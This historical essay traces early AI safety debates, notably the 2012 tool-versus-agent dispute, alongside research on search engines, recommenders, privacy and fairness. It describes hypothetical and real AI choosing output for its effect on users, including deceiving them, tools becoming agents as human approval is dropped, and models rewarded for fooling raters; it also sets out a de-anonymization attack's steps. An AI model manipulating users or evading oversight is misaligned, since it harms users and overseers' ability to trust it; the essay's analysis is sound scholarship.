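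In August 2011 the conference met at Google in Mountain View. Karnofsky had described it as Google's AGI conference in his notes from earlier that year. On Thursday afternoon Omohundro spoke in a workshop on the ethics of advanced AGI, along with Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute. Norvig helped open the main conference at eight that evening. Yudkowsky and Dewey had papers in the poster session the next day.

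The safety writers had therefore brought their arguments to the company that ran the world's largest search engine. The AGI Conference's *Schedule* (2011) lists talks by Shulman on risk-averse preferences and Salamon on whole brain emulation, the copying of a human brain into software. Itamar Arel discussed the risk that learning from rewards would produce a hostile AGI. No title on the four-day programme refers to web search, adverts or recommendations. Arel's subject could have led to a discussion of systems that learn from clicks, but his title suggests that the talk was about AGI.

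### Machine ethics and the AAAI panel

The AAAI, the main professional society for AI researchers, held a symposium on machine ethics in the autumn of 2005. Of the first dozen titles in the symposium's contents list (AAAI, 2005), five mention robots or robotics and none mentions search, adverts or recommendations. One paper described "Utilibot", a mobile robot designed to follow utilitarian ethics, and another was about what statistics could do for ethics. The organisers' report, *The status of machine ethics* (2007), gave the field's ultimate goal as "creating an ethical machine".

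Hibbard, whose paper the organisers had rejected, wrote in his *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics* that every paper on how to build an ethical machine relied on logic, except one by Marcello Guarini, who trained a neural network on examples. Hibbard thought the symposium should have considered reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The rejection gave him a motive to criticise the symposium, but his description fits MedEthEx, which learned a logical rule. Researchers who wanted to give machines explicit moral principles had little reason to study an advert ranker, because nobody was asking it to make a moral decision.

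The AAAI's next discussion of the subject was much broader. In 2008 its president convened a panel of leading researchers to consider the long-term future of AI. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar, California, where biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) summarised the results that August. Eric Horvitz worked at Microsoft, whose search engine, Bing, had adopted a new click predictor that summer, and Bart Selman was a professor at Cornell.

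The panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about a large-scale loss of control over AI. Its members thought the public, novelists and futurists focused on these radical outcomes and overlooked the opportunities and problems of AI applications. They wanted people to pay attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges".

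People now make a similar complaint about the early safety writers. Yet the panel's own list of practical problems barely mentioned the web. The panel wanted research on privacy, on machines that could explain their reasoning and on smoother transfers of control between machines and people. It worried about who would be liable if an automated system gave bad medical advice or chose the wrong target for a weapon, and about robots that appeared to have feelings. The benefits it expected from AI included better information retrieval, the field that includes search engines. It brought up personalised services only because they might threaten privacy. Horvitz and Selman did not mention advertising, recommendations or the possibility that a search engine might influence its users' beliefs.

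The panel came nearest to the subject when it discussed crime, including the possibility that AI might one day learn a great deal about individuals over long periods and then secretly act against them. The two chairs knew of no case of this happening, and had in mind malicious software and hostile governments. Companies such as Amazon already kept long records of their customers' purchases, but they used these to sell things, and the panel apparently did not see that as the same kind of problem.

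The document is a short interim summary of several months of calls and emails, so the panellists may have discussed much more. It still weakens the idea that the safety writers missed something their more practical colleagues could see. The panel had the expertise, it rejected the safety writers' main scenario, and one of its chairs worked for a company with a search engine. The panel was also relaxed about the whole subject. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, Selman recalled a general feeling that AI needed careful study but no urgent action, and that warnings from outside the field were alarmist.

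### Machine-learning conferences

The engineers' own conferences could have been a better place to discuss how learned systems affect the public. Abeba Birhane and colleagues tested this in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), using 100 highly cited papers from ICML and NeurIPS, two of the main machine-learning conferences. The papers were from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019.

The team read the papers line by line and noted how authors justified their choice of project, which qualities they praised in their own work and whether they considered possible harms. Only 15 per cent of the papers explained how the project connected to a need in society, and 1 per cent discussed its potential for harm. The team identified 59 values. The most common included performance, efficiency, novelty and generalisation (how well a method works on new data).

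Many of these papers proposed general methods, and their authors may not have known how the methods would be used. Conference papers are also short, and NeurIPS did not ask authors to discuss the wider effects of their work until 2020. Authors who didn't mention harm in a paper on faster training may still have thought about it. The most-cited papers may differ from the rest, and the two percentages combine papers written ten years apart, so they can't give the exact share for the 2000s.

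Even so, with a figure of 1 per cent, engineers were probably not having the discussion that the safety writers neglected. ICML was one of the places where they presented web systems, and Graepel and colleagues described Bing's click predictor there in 2010. The failures that engineers reported had usually lost their employers clicks, users or money. Someone who attended ICML in 2009 would have learned a lot about making predictions more accurate but very little about how the software affected the people whose behaviour it predicted.

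## The 2012 dispute over tools and agents

In 2011 and 2012, Google Maps became the main example in an argument about the safety of AGI. Karnofsky, who was reviewing the Singularity Institute for GiveWell, asked why its staff assumed that an advanced AI would act in the world by itself. He noted that Google Maps planned routes far better than he could but only showed them to people.

### Karnofsky's program

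Karnofsky first argued the point with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped build Skype and who supported the Institute. They spoke by phone on 10 May 2011 and then exchanged emails. The record they published, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), runs until late June. Dario Amodei, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic ten years later, was also on the call. He suggested that Google or Facebook might soon come up with insights that changed people's view of intelligent systems, and wondered whether the Institute's work would still be relevant. Tallinn doubted that such companies would produce these insights, except possibly Google, which he believed was working on AGI. He expected surprises to come from neuroscientists and AGI start-ups.

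Tallinn worried that even a machine built only to answer questions might do terrible things in search of an answer, such as turning the whole planet into computing hardware. Karnofsky replied with the example of arithmetic. Once people understood it well enough to program it, computers overtook them almost overnight, and no computer had to rewrite its own code. He thought the same could happen with prediction, and on 18 May he wrote out a short program to show what he meant. Line by line, it does this:

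1. Work out what the user wants and turn it into a utility function.
2. Take an action from a fixed list of all possible actions.
3. Predict the outcome of that action from a fixed set of data.
4. Score the outcome with the utility function.
5. If the score is the highest so far, store the action and its score. Return to line 2 until the list runs out.
6. Report the stored action to the user, with predictions that the user can explore.

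Suppose a driver asks for the quickest way to the airport, and the three possible routes take 50, 40 and 45 minutes. The program stores the first route, replaces it with the second and rejects the third. It then displays the second route and stops. A driver who prefers the coast road can change the request and run the program again.

Karnofsky thought that only the prediction function had to exceed what people and computers could already do. He asked Tallinn which function worried him, and Tallinn chose the same one. Tallinn later called it a rug under which Karnofsky had swept all the potential problems, since any predictor good enough to count as AGI would itself be a powerful system. Karnofsky answered that people estimate the consequences of actions without performing them, and that computers evaluate complicated formulas all the time without interfering in the world.

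Tallinn also asked what people would do with such a program. Anyone could turn it into an agent by adding a "main loop", a few lines of code that repeatedly query it for the best action and carry out the answer. He imagined a loop that kept querying it for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that the program would be enormously dangerous, but mainly because its owner could use it to take over the world. He did not expect people to connect it to anything that could act until they were very confident that this was safe. Tallinn thought that rival groups would be under pressure to cut the time their machines spent waiting for a human.

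By the end they disagreed mostly about probabilities. Tallinn thought there was less than a 10 per cent chance, and probably less than 1 per cent, that the first AGI would be a harmless adviser and that nobody would use it to create a more dangerous kind.

Karnofsky published a long critique of the Institute on 11 May 2012. It drew 1,277 comments on LessWrong, the discussion site where many of the safety writers posted, according to the site's page *Tool AI*. A reader reposted the relevant part as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012). In it, Karnofsky argued that a tool and an agent differ by a single instruction. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, but the tool then summarises the calculation for a person, while the agent carries out the action.

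Programmers can usually separate the two steps, so Karnofsky thought that anyone able to build the agent could build the tool instead. Nothing in the tool's instructions rewards it for getting its advice accepted, so he saw no reason to expect it to trick anybody. He wrote that every application he knew of, including Google Search, worked essentially as a tool. One of his main complaints about the Institute was that it had published almost nothing on building tools instead of agents.

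Karnofsky noticed that the Institute's theory did not describe the software people were using. But he was interested in how Google Maps was built, and assumed it was harmless.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied that summer, arguing that Karnofsky's few lines of code hid most of the difficulty, starting with the list of all possible actions. Even a route planner cannot check every route, so it uses a shortcut such as A* search, which explores the most promising partial routes first. On a harder problem, the answer will depend on both the shortcuts and the utility function.

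He also doubted that a faster copy of human prediction would be enough. Researchers needed about 30 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube take at least 20 moves to solve, and then to write a program that could solve any position in 20. A machine that improved on such results would have to do original research and write its own programs.

Yudkowsky's point about the last line, the report, matters most for web systems. He argued that somebody has to define what makes a report good. If the machine scores its reports by how accurate the user's beliefs are afterwards, it is choosing words for their effect on the user's mind. In an example he borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine reports that death is certain and close, the patient gives up, and the report comes true. If the machine scored reports by their results, it might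 tell the user something false because that would lead the user to do what the machine rated best.

Karnofsky's program does not score its reports, so this objection does not apply to it as written. Yudkowsky argued that a useful version would have to score them. If the chess computer Deep Blue advises you to move a pawn and you ask why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible moves. Any explanation short enough to read includes only part of that tree, and somebody or something must choose which part.

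Yudkowsky also disputed the claim about existing software. He pointed out that computers reallocate memory and cars adjust the fuel mix without their owners' approval, and that trading programs place orders in microseconds. His examples did not include search advertising, which would have been at least as good, since nobody approved the winning adverts.

He answered the charge of neglect by saying that tool AI had not been the obvious solution for other experts either. Ray Kurzweil wanted to merge people with machines, and Norvig's textbook covered the risks of AI in three and a half pages without mentioning the idea. This is a fair defence of the Institute's failure to discuss one proposal, but it does not explain why its staff had so rarely started from software in use.

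In the comments, Karnofsky and Yudkowsky came close to testing their views on a real recommender system. Karnofsky argued that ordinary software often represents the world in ways people cannot follow, but engineers still manage to build displays that make it understandable. Yudkowsky replied that the winning Netflix Prize entry blended 107 algorithms, and that its conclusions would be considerably harder to explain than those of Google Maps. Karnofsky guessed that the winners had good ways of seeing why their system recommended what it did. They could have settled this by asking the winners, and Karnofsky said he might look into it, though not as a high priority.

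He also told the Institute that detailed examples of existing software for which the tool approach had failed would help. A reader suggested cryptography and the space shuttle. That year, Microsoft's engineers published their accounts of Bing's bug and its feedback loops. They had full access to the system and could build any display they wanted, but they could still draw wrong conclusions from its numbers.

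### The same program on a video site

Karnofsky's program could also run a video site, which would use it whenever somebody opened the home page. The possible actions would be the videos that could go at the top, and the data would be records of past viewing. The utility would be predicted watch time, even for a viewer who had come for help with a dripping tap.

| Video at the top | Predicted watch time | What the program does |
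|---|---|---|
| How to fix a dripping tap | 4 minutes | Stores it |
| The world's worst plumbing disasters | 11 minutes | Stores it in place of the first |
| A quiz show | 7 minutes | Rejects it |

The site looks like a tool by Karnofsky's definition, because it has scored some options and displayed the best one, the plumbing disasters, and the viewer is free to scroll past.

However, a driver who uses Google Maps supplies the goal, whereas the video site's owners chose watch time before the viewer arrived. Google Maps also scores the action of driving along a route, so showing the route and driving it are separate events. On the video site, the action being scored is showing a video, so displaying the answer carries out the action. The last line of the program, the only instruction that separated a tool from an agent, therefore no longer distinguishes them.

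Each viewer gets only a suggestion, but the total effect can be very large. If 50 million people open the page each day and one in ten watches the top video because it is at the top, a small change in the scores can redirect five million views a day.

Such a site also has Tallinn's main loop. Its servers run the program for one viewer after another, record what each does, and add those records to the data, which Karnofsky had assumed would stay fixed. The loop alone doesn't reward changing what viewers like. It would do so only if the score also counted their later viewing.

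All the parts of this argument were available in 2012. Karnofsky had written the program, Tallinn had described the loop, and Yudkowsky had explained how a machine might choose output for its effect on the user. YouTube changed its objective to watch time that year.

Several readers came close to putting the parts together, mostly when discussing Google Maps. One imagined a fleet of Google's self-driving cars that took directions from Maps while Maps predicted traffic from the cars' positions, and suggested that the two might "unintentionally agentize by shaping the traffic". Another answered that Maps planned each route separately and ignored that route's effect on other drivers. A third pointed out that people would find it extremely hard to supervise all the answers Maps gave to a whole city. Someone replied that Maps was still a tool because it did not force anyone to go anywhere. Somebody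 else asked whether people would not simply get used to going wherever Google's "recommend bot" sent them.

In another discussion of the critique, a reader wrote, "Google Maps does not manipulate you, because it does not see you." The reader meant that Maps does not include people's reactions in its calculations, whereas an AGI might. But a recommender does include them, since predicting watch time means predicting how somebody will react.

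Readers who looked for existing agents tended to choose machines that moved or traded. One classed Google search as a tool and a cleaning robot as an agent. Another proposed watching what happened to military drones as a test of whether people would let tools run themselves. None of these readers asked how a recommender or advertising system already in use was affecting its users.

### From tools to services

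Later writers paid more attention to what happens when people follow a tool's advice. The LessWrong post *Tools want to become agents* points out that a tool might get people to consult it often and always do as it suggests, which would indirectly make it an agent. When a video site starts the next video automatically, its recommendation takes effect without the viewer having to follow it.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2016), made the fullest case against tool AI. One of its two main arguments is economic. If a program takes a second to reach a decision and a person takes another second to approve it, even an infinitely fast program would only halve the total time, so the owner has a growing incentive to remove the person. People may also stop adding anything useful. Chess players who worked with computers once improved on the computers' play, but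 by about 2007 human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong move, increasingly decided their games.

Gwern's other argument is that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, first learned to predict the moves in human games. It became superhuman only after playing against itself and exploring positions that those games did not contain. Bing's engine had a modest version of this advantage when it tried out adverts whose performance was uncertain. Gwern's argument shows that the best agent should match or beat the best tool, given enough data, but not that the difference will be worth the risk in every job. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the move from tools to agents.

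Gwern applied the argument to live products in an essay he has revised since 2016. Drivers who follow Google Maps change the traffic it predicts, and people, especially in Los Angeles, have accused such services of making traffic worse. Google also presumably tests changes on its users and keeps the ones that increase use. Gwern concluded that Google Maps, Karnofsky's model example of a tool, might really be a "secret agent" with a goal that nobody had clearly written down.

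A footnote deals with YouTube, which had moved from predicting the next video to using REINFORCE, an algorithm that learns from rewards and takes account of the later effects of each recommendation. In a talk in May 2019, the project's lead author called it "The largest single launch improvement in YouTube for two years" and explained that "We can really lead the users toward a different state", whereas the older models recommended what was familiar. The system being praised was similar to one Yudkowsky had described in 2012, a machine that chose its output for its effect on the user.

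Eric Drexler, a researcher at FHI best known for his work on nanotechnology, defended a version of the case for tools. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) suggested that general intelligence might take the form of a comprehensive set of AI services, each with a limited task. According to Gwern, Drexler thinks narrow tools will win economically despite the advantages of agents. A reader of the 2012 exchange had drawn a similar contrast between one program that can solve any problem and thousands of narrow ones that work together with people in between.

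Drexler also offered an explanation for why the field had pictured single agents. Studies of superintelligence typically treated AI as the mind of a rational agent with a utility function, a concept that began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. His account fits Omohundro, who took a central step of his argument from economics. People who start from a model of a person will probably look for one mind with long-term plans, and may overlook an advert server that maximises expected value one page at a time.

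That cannot be the whole explanation, because Karnofsky rejected the model and began with a real web product, yet he still did not ask how such products affected their users.

### The agents of 2025 and 2026

A language model is a prediction function that estimates what comes next in a text, having learned from more data than anyone could read. Companies have turned such models into agents much as Tallinn described. A fairly simple program runs the model's output as a command on a computer, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. By 2026 the leading models were working through long software and research tasks in this way, often without a person approving each step.

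Tallinn, Yudkowsky and Gwern were therefore right to doubt that AI would remain a tool. Karnofsky had expected people to wait until they were very confident of safety, but companies released agents while their methods for aligning and monitoring them were still imperfect. Gwern's economic argument probably explains most of this, since somebody with a broken program would rather have it repaired than get good advice on repairing it.

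Yudkowsky's worry about reports also looks better founded now. OpenAI trained its models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and Gwern notes that the raters were easily fooled by answers that were fluent but wrong. Such training rewards a model for its effect on the reader, which is only roughly the same as rewarding it for being right.

Karnofsky was right that very capable predictors could arrive before any machine had rewritten itself into a superintelligence. He also expected people to build such a predictor by imitating humans. Language models do learn by imitating human writing, though he had in mind imitating the brain's algorithm. Drexler's forecast was partly right. Companies do assign models to many limited tasks, but a few general models now do much of the work he expected specialised services to share.

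Amodei's suggestion on the 2011 phone call has held up better than most of what the others said. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind these language models, in 2017, and translation was one of the first things they used it for.

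## The fields that did study web systems

Lawyers, philosophers and privacy researchers studied the risks of search engines and recommender systems throughout the 2000s, but they seldom called the subject AI. Some of their work contributed to research on the fairness of learned systems, a field that took shape in 2014 and had little contact with AI safety.

### Search engines as gatekeepers

The best-known early critique of search engines is *Shaping the Web* (2000), by Lucas Introna, a lecturer in information systems at the London School of Economics, and Helen Nissenbaum, then at Princeton. They argued that search engines systematically left out some kinds of site and gave prominence to others, partly by design and partly by accident. An engine could leave out a page before ranking anything, by not indexing it. The web then had about 800 million pages, and no leading engine indexed more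 than about 16 per cent of them, according to *Searching Web Equality*, The Wilson Quarterly's digest of the article.

Introna and Nissenbaum doubted that competition would solve the problem, because they expected a market in search to cater to mass tastes. They wanted public oversight and wanted search companies to disclose how they indexed and ranked pages.

Laura Granka, who was at both Stanford and Google, pointed out in *The Politics of Search* (2010) that neither had happened ten years later. She thought that publishing a ranking formula would help spammers more than searchers, and that rival engines could copy it, which would leave users with less choice. Both objections are reasonable, but they do not apply if a regulator inspects the formula in private.

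Granka also described clicks as the most basic measure search engines use to infer relevance, and compared them to votes. The comparison overstates how well clicks measure relevance, since people mostly click whichever result is at the top.

In June 2005 the International Review of Information Ethics devoted an issue to search engines. Its editorial, *On IRIE Vol. 3* (2005), said that the debate so far had mostly been about whether search companies needed regulation or could regulate themselves. The philosopher Lawrence Hinman opened his article, *Esse est indicato in Google* (2005), with a rumour from late 2004 that photographs of prisoner abuse at Abu Ghraib had disappeared from Google's image search, although other engines still found them. Google denied any political motive, and outsiders could do little to check. Hinman complained that search engines were opaque and had almost no independent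 oversight. He also worried about censorship and the monitoring of people's search histories.

Some contributors to the issue wanted more neutral results, but Blanke (2005), in *Ethical subjectification and search engines*, argued that search engines are meant to give subjective results and fail because the technology can never make the results subjective enough.

This literature was small. As late as 2012, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Search Engines and Ethics* found relatively few philosophical works on search engines, and only a handful by philosophers on the ethics of search.

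### Personalised news

In *Republic.com* (2001), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein worried about the "Daily Me", a newspaper containing only what its reader has chosen in advance. He thought a democracy needs people to come across material they would not have picked, and to have some experiences in common. He also cited research showing that people who discuss an issue with like-minded others tend to develop more extreme views. In a sample of 60 political websites, about 60 per cent linked to sites with similar views and only 15 per cent linked to sites with opposing views.

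Sunstein distinguished between what people choose as consumers and what they want as citizens. Someone might read only about sport and still want to live in a well-informed country. Three years later, Yudkowsky drew a similar distinction between a person's decision and their volition. Sunstein applied his distinction to media that people were already using, while Yudkowsky applied his to a future superintelligence.

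In Sunstein's account, readers did most of the filtering themselves. Eli Pariser, a political activist, instead blamed software in *The Filter Bubble* (2011). Google had begun to personalise search results for all its users in December 2009. During the Gulf of Mexico oil spill in 2010, Pariser asked two friends to search for "BP". One got investment information about BP and the other got news of the spill. Pariser also noticed that Facebook had stopped showing him posts from conservative friends, apparently because he clicked more often on links from liberal ones. In his view, the filter bubble was new because each person is alone in it, cannot see it and never chose to enter it.

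Pariser was describing a feedback loop. In a simple model of how it could work, a feed starts with equal numbers of liberal and conservative posts, and a reader clicks 20 per cent of the liberal ones and 10 per cent of the conservative ones. Each day the feed divides its space in proportion to the previous day's clicks. The liberal share rises to 67 per cent, then 80, then 89, although the reader's tastes have not changed. If the feed used click rates instead of total clicks, the share would stop at 67 per cent.

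The size of the effect therefore depends on design details that the companies kept secret. Pariser's examples could not establish it, since two people's results can differ for many reasons, including where they live. Researchers later tested the filter bubble hypothesis on real feeds.

Pariser's account was much closer to the concerns of AI safety than most writing about the web, because it described software that optimized a proxy metric and influenced its users as a result.

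### The Netflix data

Privacy researchers found a danger in the data that web systems learn from. For its prize contest, Netflix published the ratings of 480,189 subscribers, roughly an eighth of its customers, after removing their names. The company assured people that subscribers probably could not find themselves in the data, even if they knew all their own ratings.

Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that this was wrong. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, of the University of Texas at Austin, imagined an attacker who knows a little about someone's viewing, perhaps from a chat at work. The attack has four steps:

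1. Compare what the attacker knows with every record, and give a record points for each film with a similar rating and date.
2. Give more points for obscure films, by dividing by the logarithm of the number of subscribers who rated the film. A film with 100 ratings counts 2.5 times as much as one with 100,000.
3. Add up the points for each record.
4. Accept the best match only if it beats the second best by more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores. Otherwise, conclude that there is no match.

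Seven-eighths of Netflix's customers were not in the data, so without the last step the attacker would often identify the wrong person.

An attacker who knew eight of a subscriber's ratings could identify the subscriber's record 99 per cent of the time, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68 per cent of subscribers. Even without dates, an attacker who knew six out of eight films outside the 500 most-rated could identify 84 per cent of subscribers.

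The researchers then tried the method on a few dozen people who had posted public ratings on the Internet Movie Database. They found two matches, which scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the next-best candidates. For nearly everyone else, the lead was no more than 2. One of the matched records contained strong opinions on political and religious films that the person had not rated publicly. The sample was too small to show how many people were at risk. The researchers had no independent confirmation of the two identities, but a chance match with a lead of 28 standard deviations is very unlikely.

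In 2010 Netflix cancelled a second contest after a lawsuit and questions from a US regulator. The privacy researchers had used public data and a short formula to find a definite harm in a popular product.

### Names and arrest records

Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, had done some of the earlier work on re-identification that Narayanan and Shmatikov cite. When she searched for her own name, she saw an advert in which Instant Checkmate, a company that sold public records, asked whether Latanya Sweeney had been arrested. The company had no arrest record for her.

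To find out whether this was a pattern, Sweeney (2013), in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, took 63 first names that American parents had given mainly to black babies or mainly to white ones. Most came from earlier research on birth records. She used web searches such as "Ebony PhD" and a people-finding site to collect 2,184 full names of real people with these first names. She then searched for each one on Google and on the Reuters news site, which carried Google adverts. The table shows how many of Instant Checkmate's adverts suggested an arrest.

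| Site | Names given mainly to black babies | Names given mainly to white babies |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 291 of 488 (60%) | 308 of 638 (48%) |
| Google | 335 of 366 (92%) | 53 of 66 (80%) |

If the wording had nothing to do with race, a gap as large as the one on Reuters would appear in fewer than one in a thousand such studies. Sweeney also applied a test that US regulators use for hiring, which compares how often two groups get the better outcome. On Reuters, 40 per cent of the adverts for black-identifying names were neutral, against 52 per cent for white-identifying names. The ratio is 77 per cent, below the regulators' threshold of 80 per cent.

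The difference was even bigger on Google. Instant Checkmate's adverts appeared for 366 black-identifying names and only 66 white-identifying ones, although the sample contained more white-identifying names.

Sweeney could not establish the cause, but one possibility was that Google's system had learned from clicks. An advertiser could supply several versions of an advert, and Google would show them equally often at first, then favour whichever got the most clicks. If people who searched for black-identifying names were more likely to click the version about an arrest, the system would learn to show it more often for those names, even without any information about race. Alternatively, Instant Checkmate might have supplied different adverts for different names. The company denied this, and said it gave Google the same text for groups of surnames, whatever the first name.

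Around 2011 Bostrom and Yudkowsky had imagined a bank whose software turned down black applicants without knowing their race. If the click explanation is right, Sweeney had found a real system with much the same fault. She found the pattern without access to Google's software, but she would have needed that access to find the cause.

### The start of fairness research

Sweeney suggested that advertising software could take account of the law and of its effects on society, and pointed to work by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues. Their paper *Fairness through Awareness* (2011) used online adverts for credit cards as an example. It proposed that a system should treat similar people similarly:

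difference in treatment ≤ difference between the people

If two people differ by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the respects that matter for a loan, their chances of seeing the best offer may differ by at most 10 percentage points. The mathematics doesn't determine which respects matter or how to measure them, so people must make those decisions, which are the difficult part.

Other definitions compare groups, and they can conflict. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in one group would repay a loan, and 40 of 100 in another. A lender that predicts repayment perfectly makes no errors in either group, but accepts 60 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second. To accept 50 per cent of each, it must reject ten people who would repay and lend to ten who would not.

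Solon Barocas, Nissenbaum's former doctoral student, and Moritz Hardt, one of Dwork's co-authors, organised the first workshop on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency in Machine Learning at the NeurIPS conference in December 2014. They later wrote a textbook on fairness with Narayanan. The people who had studied search engines, private data and adverts therefore had direct links to the new field.

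Research on algorithmic fairness had other sources too. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) traces it to data-mining researchers who had become aware of bias, and to older work on bias in computer systems. Legal scholars also contributed, as did journalists, notably through a ProPublica investigation of software that courts used in decisions about defendants awaiting trial. In 2017, the founders of a workshop on the subject turned it into an annual conference, now called FAccT.

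AI safety was also becoming more organised. A month after the first fairness workshop, researchers met in Puerto Rico to discuss how to make AI safe and beneficial. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) lists the fairness workshop alongside OpenAI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety research group at Berkeley, as achievements of a single AI community. Belfield worked at a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, so at least one person on the safety side saw the two groups as allies.

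Dean and colleagues emphasise how safety and fairness researchers differ. In their account, safety researchers want a machine to learn people's preferences by observing their behaviour, so that the designer doesn't have to decide what matters in each case. Fairness researchers start from standards that institutions already claim to follow, such as equal treatment, and try to express them in an algorithm. Both groups have something to study in a recommender system, since it learns from behaviour and also determines whose work gets seen.

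### How far apart the fields are

*Mind the Gap!* (2025), by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, is the largest attempt to measure the distance between AI safety and AI ethics research. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keyword lists and a language model to select the 6,442 papers about safety or ethics, which had 20,690 authors. They classified 2,874 papers as pure safety, 2,959 as pure ethics and 609 as mixed, depending on which keywords matched. Then they drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers, linking any two who had written a paper together.

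They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between authors in the same category. Authors in different categories were also harder to connect through chains of co-authors. Within five steps, 16.9 per cent of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author were connected, compared with 21.5 per cent when the researchers kept the network but shuffled the labels at random.

Roytburg and Miller's evidence that contact between the two camps depends on a few people is also weaker than it looks. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the camps, but the figure was still 52.9 per cent when the labels were shuffled. Most of that concentration arises because a few people in any field co-author with many others.

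The study also classified 2,328 of the 4,564 regular authors in its network, or 51 per cent, as mixed, so the field is not simply two camps, although some of these authors may have matched a keyword from the other side without having much interest in it. The data start in 2020 and so cannot show how far apart people were in 2008, when fairness research had no conference and AI safety had only a handful of researchers.

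Social research helps explain how such a separation can last. In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the AI safety community's career advice, web forums, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce one another, so that the community teaches people which problems matter as it recruits them. A newcomer could then easily learn a great deal about superintelligence without meeting anyone who studies search engines.

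*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, and interviewed 17, about research on human subjects, such as experiments, interviews and fieldwork. Most respondents thought this research was valuable, but technical researchers tended to value it less than others did and collaborated less across disciplines. Lack of time, money and access to participants also discouraged such research. The team recruited mainly through a conference that brings the two fields together, so the sample probably overrepresents people open to collaboration.

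This difference over methods matters for web systems because researchers can study a hypothetical agent with mathematics alone, but they have to study readers to find out what a news feed does to them. Bo and colleagues draw a warning from research on explainable AI, where engineers assumed that explanations would help people use a system better. Experiments then showed that explanations could make people rely on the system too much and make worse decisions.

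### A division of labour

One defence of the early safety writers is that they left web systems to people better suited to study them. Lawyers knew more about free speech, and privacy researchers knew more about databases. A four-person institute could have added little to Sweeney's study, while hardly anyone else was working on superintelligence.

The two kinds of risk may also call for different standards of evidence. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that safety research must rule out rare disasters, whereas mainstream AI research tries to improve average performance. A system that works 99.9 per cent of the time is excellent by the usual standard, but the remaining 0.1 per cent could include a catastrophe. The paper compares safety with mainstream AI, not with ethics, but its argument suggests why a specialist in extreme risks might not spend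 time on adverts.

Research on worst cases could also include web systems. Google, for example, feared that a learned ranking formula might make rare but very bad errors.

Division of labour also requires people to exchange what they produce, but the early safety writers rarely used the findings of those who studied the web, and the search ethicists had little use for theories of rational agents. No one seems to have planned the division, either. The two groups came from different disciplines, and critics on each side later gave reasons for staying apart. Roytburg and Miller summarise the two main complaints. One is that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people who are suffering harm now, and the other is that demands for justice are often too vague for engineers to act on.

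The defence is strongest for privacy and discrimination, where other researchers did good work without help from the safety writers. It is weaker for what happens when a system scores well by influencing the people it learns from. Pariser described this feedback loop but not the system's objective or time horizon, which would determine how far the loop went. The safety writers had the concepts to analyse both, but were applying them to hypothetical machines.

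## Alignment research on recommender systems since 2016

From 2016, some alignment researchers turned from hypothetical designs to the kinds of machine learning that companies already used. Only a few of them studied recommender systems, and they experimented almost entirely on simulated users. Their results are still relevant to the early safety writers, who could have used some of the same methods in the 2000s.

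### The turn to ordinary machine learning

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) argued that researchers could study accidents in machine learning without imagining a superintelligence, and could discuss them more precisely that way. Three of its six authors, including Dario Amodei, worked at Google. Amodei had joined Karnofsky's call with Tallinn in 2011.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) defines an accident as harmful behaviour that the designers did not intend, and illustrates five causes with an office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster. If it earns points for seeing no mess, it might turn off its camera. It might throw away somebody's phone because asking about every object takes too long. It might try a wet mop on an electrical socket, or use methods it learned in an office in a factory where they are dangerous.

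"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" devotes only a few sentences to web systems. It illustrates a feedback loop with an advert system that shows popular adverts in larger type, so an advert that gets a brief burst of clicks can dominate permanently. Amodei and colleagues thought engineers could catch a broken loop in testing or replace the system afterwards, at the cost of "a temporary loss of revenue". They also wrote that systems which only output a recommendation, such as speech software, usually have limited potential to cause harm. They expected more trouble from machines that control things directly, such as industrial equipment.

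Karnofsky had made much the same assumption about Google Maps. By 2016 it was harder to defend, since YouTube had been maximising watch time for four years. The paper did warn that these problems could worsen in systems that act over longer periods, and recommender systems were moving in that direction.

In November 2016, Paul Christiano argued that alignment researchers should concentrate on "prosaic" AGI, meaning AGI built without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He thought there was more than a 10 per cent chance that people would build AGI this way, probably by extending reinforcement learning. He wanted researchers to concentrate on it because they could already write down roughly what the code would look like. Some people at MIRI believed that nobody could align such a system. Christiano replied that nobody had shown this, and that a convincing demonstration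 would be important because it would give AI researchers a reason to slow down.

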